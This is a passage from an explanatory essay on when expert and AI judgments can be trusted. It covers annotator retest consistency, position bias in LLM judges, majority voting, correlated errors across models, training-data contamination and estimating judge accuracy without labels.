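By this standard, graphology and the Draw-a-Person signs fail the first condition, because the cues are not valid. However much they practiced, clinicians could not have learned to detect suspicious people from signs that are unrelated to suspiciousness. The typhoid doctor's case fails the second condition, because real signs of typhoid existed but his own examinations made it impossible for him to learn which signs they were. The economist Robin Hogarth uses the term "wicked environments" for settings like the doctor's, in which people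 learn the wrong lessons. These environments are one source of wicked cases, but a single misleading question can also be wicked in an otherwise friendly environment.

The conditions apply to individual tasks rather than whole professions. Auditors may be skilled at judging ordinary accounts but poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have this patchy expertise. Such expertise encourages overconfidence, because success at one task can make people feel competent at another.

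An employer can often check the second condition without knowing any correct answers, by asking how soon the judges learn that they were wrong and whether they ever hear about the cases they rejected. The first condition is harder to check. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is close to impossible partly because Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better at it than people who just read newspapers. Tetlock had to wait years for the outcomes that showed this. When nobody has such results, the employer needs an independent reason to think the cues are valid, such as knowledge of how a disease produces its symptoms.

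In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler report a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions. The consensus does not establish how many professions meet those conditions.

### How common such failures are

Cases chosen because the experts were wrong cannot show how often experts are wrong. Kahneman and Klein admit that researchers like Kahneman find errors more interesting than successes. Both think most intuitive judgments turn out well, but they have different hunches about how common the exceptions are.

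In a 1992 review, James Shanteau, the co-inventor of the CWS index, found evidence of expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, grain inspectors and several other groups, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and others. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. The lists cover only professions that researchers had happened to study, so they can't show what share of all professional judgment is sound.

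Poor performance can also come from inconsistency rather than a shared false belief. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues compared professionals with statistical formulas in 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. Kahneman and Klein point out that the professionals in this kind of research were mostly using weak cues inconsistently, not overlooking strong, obvious ones. A retest can reveal that inconsistency.

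Selection can also hide shared errors. A shared error is documented only after someone finds out the truth, which may take an expensive experiment. If nobody had given placebos to heart patients, the drugs might have kept their good reputation. Documented cases could therefore overstate how often experts are consistently wrong, because researchers look for them, or understate it, because most professional habits have never been tested this way.

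The judges' average accuracy limits how many cases can be wicked, since at least half of the answers on a wicked case are wrong. If judges are right 80 per cent of the time on average, 20 per cent of their answers are wrong, so at most 40 per cent of cases can be wicked. The limit is lower for cases that nearly everyone gets wrong, because each one accounts for more of the errors.

| Judges' average accuracy | Most cases that can be wicked | Most cases that 90% of judges can get wrong |
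|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 44% |
| 80% | 40% | 22% |
| 90% | 20% | 11% |
| 95% | 10% | 6% |

The first row shows that judges who beat chance could, in principle, face mostly wicked cases, but only if their majorities were smaller on the wicked cases than on the kind ones. Suppose instead that the majorities are equally large, so that a share *m* of the judges are right on every kind case and wrong on every wicked one. If a share *w* of the cases are wicked, the judges' average accuracy is

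(1 − *w*)*m* + *w*(1 − *m*).

Because *m* is more than half, accuracy is above 50 per cent only when *w*, the share of wicked cases, is below one half. So if judges have any skill on yes-or-no questions, most of their cases can't be wicked in this way. This limit offers no reassurance about graphologists, because their skill is close to zero.

High average accuracy can also hide a small group of cases in which the experts' usual answer is nearly always wrong. This could be true of the art professionals, who usually underpriced expensive works. If one woman in 200 has cancer, radiologists who cleared everyone would be right 99.5 per cent of the time but miss every cancer. They would also agree perfectly with one another and give the same answers when asked again.

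## Human labellers and AI judges

People who label text for AI systems are far from perfectly consistent, unlike radiologists who clear everyone. Abercrombie and colleagues found that 16 crowdworkers who relabelled 200 texts after two weeks changed about one label in five, even on the easiest of four tasks.

| Task | Same label from the same person | Same label from two people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a tweet is offensive | 74.4% | 68.3% |
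| Whether a text is positive, negative or objective | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Whether an expression such as "it" refers to anything | 80.5% | 76.2% |

An earlier experiment on hate speech, with a similar interval, gave almost the same retest figure, 74.5 per cent.

Comparing the two columns shows how much of the disagreement between people comes from lasting differences in view. If everyone had the same chance of giving a text a particular label, people would agree with a colleague as often as with themselves. On the tweets, two people disagreed 31.7 per cent of the time, and one person disagreed with themselves 25.6 per cent of the time. Individual inconsistency alone would therefore produce about four-fifths of the disagreement, and lasting differences account for the rest. Lasting differences account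 for about a third of the disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another, even though that sounds like a matter of logic.

The experiment can't show whether the more stable crowdworkers were more accurate, because nobody scored the labels against correct answers. The crowdworkers also differed little in stability, with retest scores ranging from 67.5 to 81.5 per cent and a standard deviation of 4.3 points. With 200 texts each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points, which could account for roughly half the variance between their scores. Only 16 of the 30 people who began the first task finished both rounds, so the least careful may have dropped out.

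Retest figures also depend on the time between the first and second labelling. Abercrombie and colleagues found that most researchers who gave enough detail had repeated texts within a single session. Two studies compared intervals, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew, so a high score from a single session is not comparable with 74 per cent after two weeks.

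Very stable labels may even be a warning sign. When Shvets had one reader label three Sumerian myths repeatedly, in two of them the reader often started the same function one segment earlier or later than before, whereas language models mostly started it in the same place. Shvets suggests that if supposedly human labels are as stable as the segment boundaries, a model may have produced them. One study estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of crowdworkers used language models for a writing task, so the concern is real. But evidence from one reader is not enough to accuse an annotator of cheating.

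### When a minority label is not a mistake

The offensive tweets in the retest came from *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), in which five people labelled each tweet. All five agreed on about 43 per cent of the tweets, and they split three to two on about 28 per cent. Among the tweets that the majority called offensive, about two in five had only a three-to-two majority. If a developer keeps only the majority label, the two dissenting labels on each of those tweets count as wrong.

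*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that reducing an item's labels to a single answer discards information, because labels can differ when people genuinely disagree or when more than one answer is plausible. Suppose a tweet contains a word that one community uses affectionately and most outsiders consider a slur. An annotator from that community labels it inoffensive, and does so again two weeks later. She is right if the question was whether the tweet offends her, even if no other annotator agrees, but she may be wrong if the question was whether it would offend most readers.

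Her repeated answer makes a slip less likely, but she might also have misread the instructions the same way twice. To find out, a manager could ask her to explain the label, or show her two tweets that differ only in that word. The annotator who goes by swear words would fail a similar test, because adding a swear word to a compliment would change her label.

Abercrombie and colleagues sorted the tweets by how well annotators agreed with themselves and with each other. For 18 per cent of the tweets, annotators were fairly consistent with themselves but disagreed with each other. For another 30 per cent, both kinds of agreement were low. A retest can therefore help a developer decide which disagreements to preserve, provided someone also checks that the dissenters understood the task.

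### Judges that favour a position

Developers often use one language model to judge the output of others, typically by showing it a question with two answers and asking which is better. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 such judges from nine providers on three sets of comparisons and collected about 541,000 judgments.

Two of the judges were extremely consistent but had a strong position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured the bias as how far one position's share of wins was from one half. Qwen 3 8B had a retest reliability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

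A judge can give repeatable verdicts and still have a position bias. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of answers. It recognises the better answer in 60 pairs, but can't tell in the other 40 and always picks whichever answer comes first. Repeating the test exactly will produce the same 100 verdicts, but swapping the order of the answers will reverse 40 of them. Over both orders, the first answer wins half of the 60 comparisons and all of the 40, or 70 per cent of the total, which is a position bias of 0.20.

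An exact repeat keeps the answers in the same order, so the judge makes the same mistakes again. Swapping the answers changes only their order, which should not affect the verdict. If one answer in each pair is better, each of the 40 reversals includes one wrong verdict, so at least 20 per cent of the judge's verdicts across both orders are wrong.

A developer can then treat the reversed verdicts as ties, which removes the bias but doesn't make the judge better at telling those answers apart. Swapping also can't expose a preference unrelated to order. A judge who always prefers the more confident-sounding answer would choose it in either position. Norman and colleagues checked separately for a preference for longer answers and found almost none, though they used only one set of instructions.

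Only 2 of the 16 judges given both tests combined high reliability with a strong position bias. But high reliability was easy to achieve, because the researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how random their word choices are, to zero. A retest score can depend as much on the temperature as on the judge, since other studies the researchers cite found that judges repeated more than 95 per cent of their verdicts at a temperature of zero but as few as 70 per cent at a temperature of 1.

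Norman and colleagues also warn that percentage agreement overstates how good the judges are. The best judge on the MT-Bench comparisons matched people's preferences 85 per cent of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute this gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. If the three verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) were equally common, 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The 85 per cent figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, which probably explains much of the rest.

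A judge's performance on one task may be a poor predictor of its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the questions have objectively correct answers.

Cronbach's alpha, another measure of reliability, can also mislead. It is high when a judge's scores on different criteria rise and fall together. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that clustered errors can raise it. For example, a judge who gives an essay high marks for accuracy and relevance because they like its style could have a higher alpha than one who assesses each criterion properly.

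### Asking one model many times

With the temperature above zero, a model can give different answers to the same question, so users often ask it many times and take the most common answer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, prove when this helps. If the model gives the correct answer with probability *p*₁, gives each wrong answer *k* with a smaller probability *p*ₖ, and answers *N* times independently, then

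chance that the most common answer is correct ≥ 1 − Σ e^(−*N*(√*p*₁ − √*p*ₖ)²), added up over every wrong answer *k*.

Suppose the model gives the correct answer half the time and two wrong answers 30 and 20 per cent of the time. With 100 attempts, the most common answer is correct at least 92 per cent of the time, and with 200, at least 99 per cent. But if the model gives a wrong answer half the time and the correct one 30 per cent of the time, the most common answer is correct at most 8 per cent of the time with 100 attempts, and less than 1 per cent with 200. For more attempts to help, the correct answer must be the one the model is most likely to give, though it doesn't need more than half the votes.

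Across many questions, taking the majority can therefore raise or lower accuracy. The table shows two hypothetical batches of 100 yes-or-no questions.

| Batch | Correct with one attempt | Correct by majority of many attempts | Same answer on two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right 60% of the time on 70 questions and 40% on 30 | 54% | 70% | 52% |
| Model is right 95% of the time on 40 questions and 40% on 60 | 62% | 40% | 67% |

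Taking the majority vote helps on the first batch and hurts on the second, even though the model starts out more accurate and more self-consistent on the second.

Some developers go further and train a model on its own majority answers. Suppose this training works perfectly, so that the model always gives what used to be its most common answer. Its accuracy would be 70 per cent on the first batch and 40 per cent on the second, but its self-consistency would be 100 per cent on both. Before training, the model answered every question correctly at least some of the time. Afterwards it would repeat the same wrong answer to each question it still got wrong, so asking again would not reveal the error. Real training also changes how a model answers other questions, so the outcome could be better or worse than this, and greater self-consistency would not show which.

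Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how well self-consistency predicts accuracy. The study used 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI models by asking each question 50 times. The table shows results for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

In the last column, the figures are approximate because they come from rounded averages.

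| Model | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority correct on those | Majority correct on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 64% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 72% | 38% |

For each model, answers with high agreement were more likely to be correct. But the most self-consistent model, GPT-4.1, was slightly less accurate overall than GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions (48 per cent against 52 per cent). Self-consistency therefore helped somewhat in deciding which of a model's answers to believe, but not in choosing a model. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

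GPT-4.1 was highly consistent but mostly wrong on 28 per cent of the questions for everyone who tested it, even though the testers had written their own prompts. Ding also found that some of the agreement came from the order of the answer options. If the options stay in the same order, asking a question 50 times repeats any position bias each time.

### Errors that models share

Asking several models instead of repeatedly asking one may not remove the biases that one model's answers share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5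 per cent for the best single model.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the legal questions. If each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one correct answer 98.7 per cent of the time. The result is therefore not enough to support the paper's view that the models collectively know the answers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. By a formula that adjusts for correlation between judges, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely more than the best single model (71.8 per cent). If the models had made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 of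 the 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those.

An answer counts as wrong here if it differs from the most common answer among 100 people. Kohli deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible answers that a minority of people also gave.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several groups of judges on 400 pairs of responses. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones available.

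| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models, each with two prompts | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All six frontier models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

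The three frontier models from different companies were equivalent to the fewest independent judges, but their majority vote was the most accurate. The equivalent number of independent judges measures how much a group's members add to one another, not how accurate they are. Using judges from different companies also did little to make their errors more independent. Frontier models from different companies had about the same error correlation (0.42) as the three Gemini models (0.40).

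Mistakes in the answer key could partly explain why the errors of accurate judges are so strongly correlated. Suppose the key is wrong on 5 per cent of the pairs, and each frontier judge is actually wrong on only 3 per cent, independently of the others. Where the key is wrong, nearly all the judges would be marked wrong together. Their measured accuracy would be about 92 per cent and their errors would have a correlation of about 0.59, close to what Hossain and colleagues found. They tested the effect of wrong labels on the small models, which make so many errors of their own that a few bad labels hardly matter. Someone should recheck the pairs that all the best judges get "wrong" before concluding that these judges share a blind spot.

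The same doubt applies to the three models that marked psychology assignments in a study by Corsi and colleagues. When each model marked the same work five times, its retest reliability was between 0.97 and nearly 1. Yet the models' combined mark was on average about 12 points above the official mark for work officially given less than 50, and about 12 points below it for first-class work. Human markers' mistakes probably don't explain all of a difference this large and regular. But each assignment had only one official mark, and in other studies the correlation between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. If a human marker undervalued a good essay and all three models marked it correctly, the models would appear to share an error.

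Some of the models' bias was easy to correct. Corsi and colleagues used 153 assignments with known marks to estimate that Claude marked 3.9 points too low. Adding 3.9 points to Claude's marks on the other assignments reduced its average error there from 7.4 to 6.7 points. More agreement between the models would not have revealed this bias. The models agreed most at Manchester Metropolitan University, where their marks were least accurate.

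Choosing more accurate judges can reduce shared errors more than choosing judges from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two judges both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

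If two judges each accept 20 per cent of false claims and the correlation between their errors (*ρ*) is 0.36, 9.8 per cent of false claims are accepted by both. Reducing *ρ* to 0.26 lowers this shared error rate only to 8.2 per cent, but halving each judge's error rate while keeping *ρ* at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2 per cent. In a test that used models' internal activity to determine their verdicts, pairing models from different families reduced *ρ* from 0.36 to 0.26, but the shared error rate fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method of determining the verdicts from internal activity, the shared error rate rose slightly.

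### Questions whose answers models have seen

Models can also agree because the answer was in all their training data. This contamination makes a model look better at judging new cases than it is. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 prediction-market questions that had already resolved. Some had resolved before the models' training data ended, so the models might have been trained on the outcomes.

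Large commercial models had a 35.8 per cent advantage over smaller ones on the full set of older and newer questions. The advantage was only 8.9 per cent on 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended. Much of the larger models' apparent forecasting skill advantage may therefore have come from outcomes that appeared in their training data, though the newer questions may also have differed in other ways.

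Douven also trained two programs to combine the models' forecasts, using 160 older questions with known outcomes. On the newer questions, both programs did better than any single model and than simple averages. So combining models can still be useful despite their shared errors, at least when there are known outcomes to learn from. Gold items for this purpose should be newer than the models' training data or never published. Otherwise, a model that has memorised the answers will score perfectly on them but may do much worse on the real work.

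### Estimating accuracy without labels

When nobody has correct answers, what a developer can learn depends on the assumptions they are willing to make. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, consider a model that judges the answers of several others. Suppose it passes a share *h* of correct answers and a smaller share *f* of wrong ones. If a share *q* of a candidate's answers are correct, the judge passes

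*f* + (*h* − *f*)*q*

of them. This rises with *q*, so the candidate with the higher pass rate is more accurate. But pass rates of 70 and 60 per cent could mean accuracies of 71 and 57 per cent (if *h* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.2), or 67 and 33 per cent (if *h* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.5). The judge's verdicts reveal the ranking but not the accuracies.

Even the ranking depends on *h* and *f* being the same for every candidate. A judge that is lenient towards its own answers breaks this assumption. Vossler and colleagues prove that a developer can exclude self-judging and still recover the ranking if there are at least two suitable judges and four candidates.

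With three or more possible scores, the ranking itself can be uncertain. Suppose candidate X gets a 2 on every question, and candidate Y gets a 1 on 30 per cent, a 2 on 50 per cent and a 3 on 20 per cent. If the judge's scores are correct, X averages 2.0 and Y averages 1.9. But if the judge gives a 2 to half of all answers that deserve a 3, and makes no other mistakes, then 40 per cent of Y's answers deserve a 3. Y's true average is then 2.1, which is higher than X's 2.0. Collecting more data from the same judge could not show which case is true.

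Kohli tried accuracy-weighted voting and the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which assumes independent errors, on the nine-model panel and three other sets of judgments. Neither method closed more than 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's real accuracy and the accuracy it would have had if the models' errors were independent.

Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate the judges' accuracy, find their shared errors and choose a voting method. When they ran a selection program on eight new datasets, with 100 labelled examples from each, it chose a simple majority vote every time. The labels may thus be more useful for judging how far to trust the majority vote than for finding a better voting method.

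Gorbett and colleagues' method needs no labels and doesn't assume that judges' errors are independent. They give two judges pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both judges accept both claims, they must share an error. In their example, two judges see 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, they also both accept the true claim. A developer who doesn't know which claims are true can still be certain that the judges share errors on at least 6 per cent of the pairs.

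The check misses the other four shared errors because at least one judge accepted only the false claim, which looks just like a correct verdict. In different tests with models' written answers, the check caught 30 to 78 per cent of the false claims that both models accepted. It catches fewer when judges have learned to treat the two claims as opposites. Training judges not to contradict themselves could therefore reduce the number of detected errors to nearly zero while the judges still accepted many of the same false claims.
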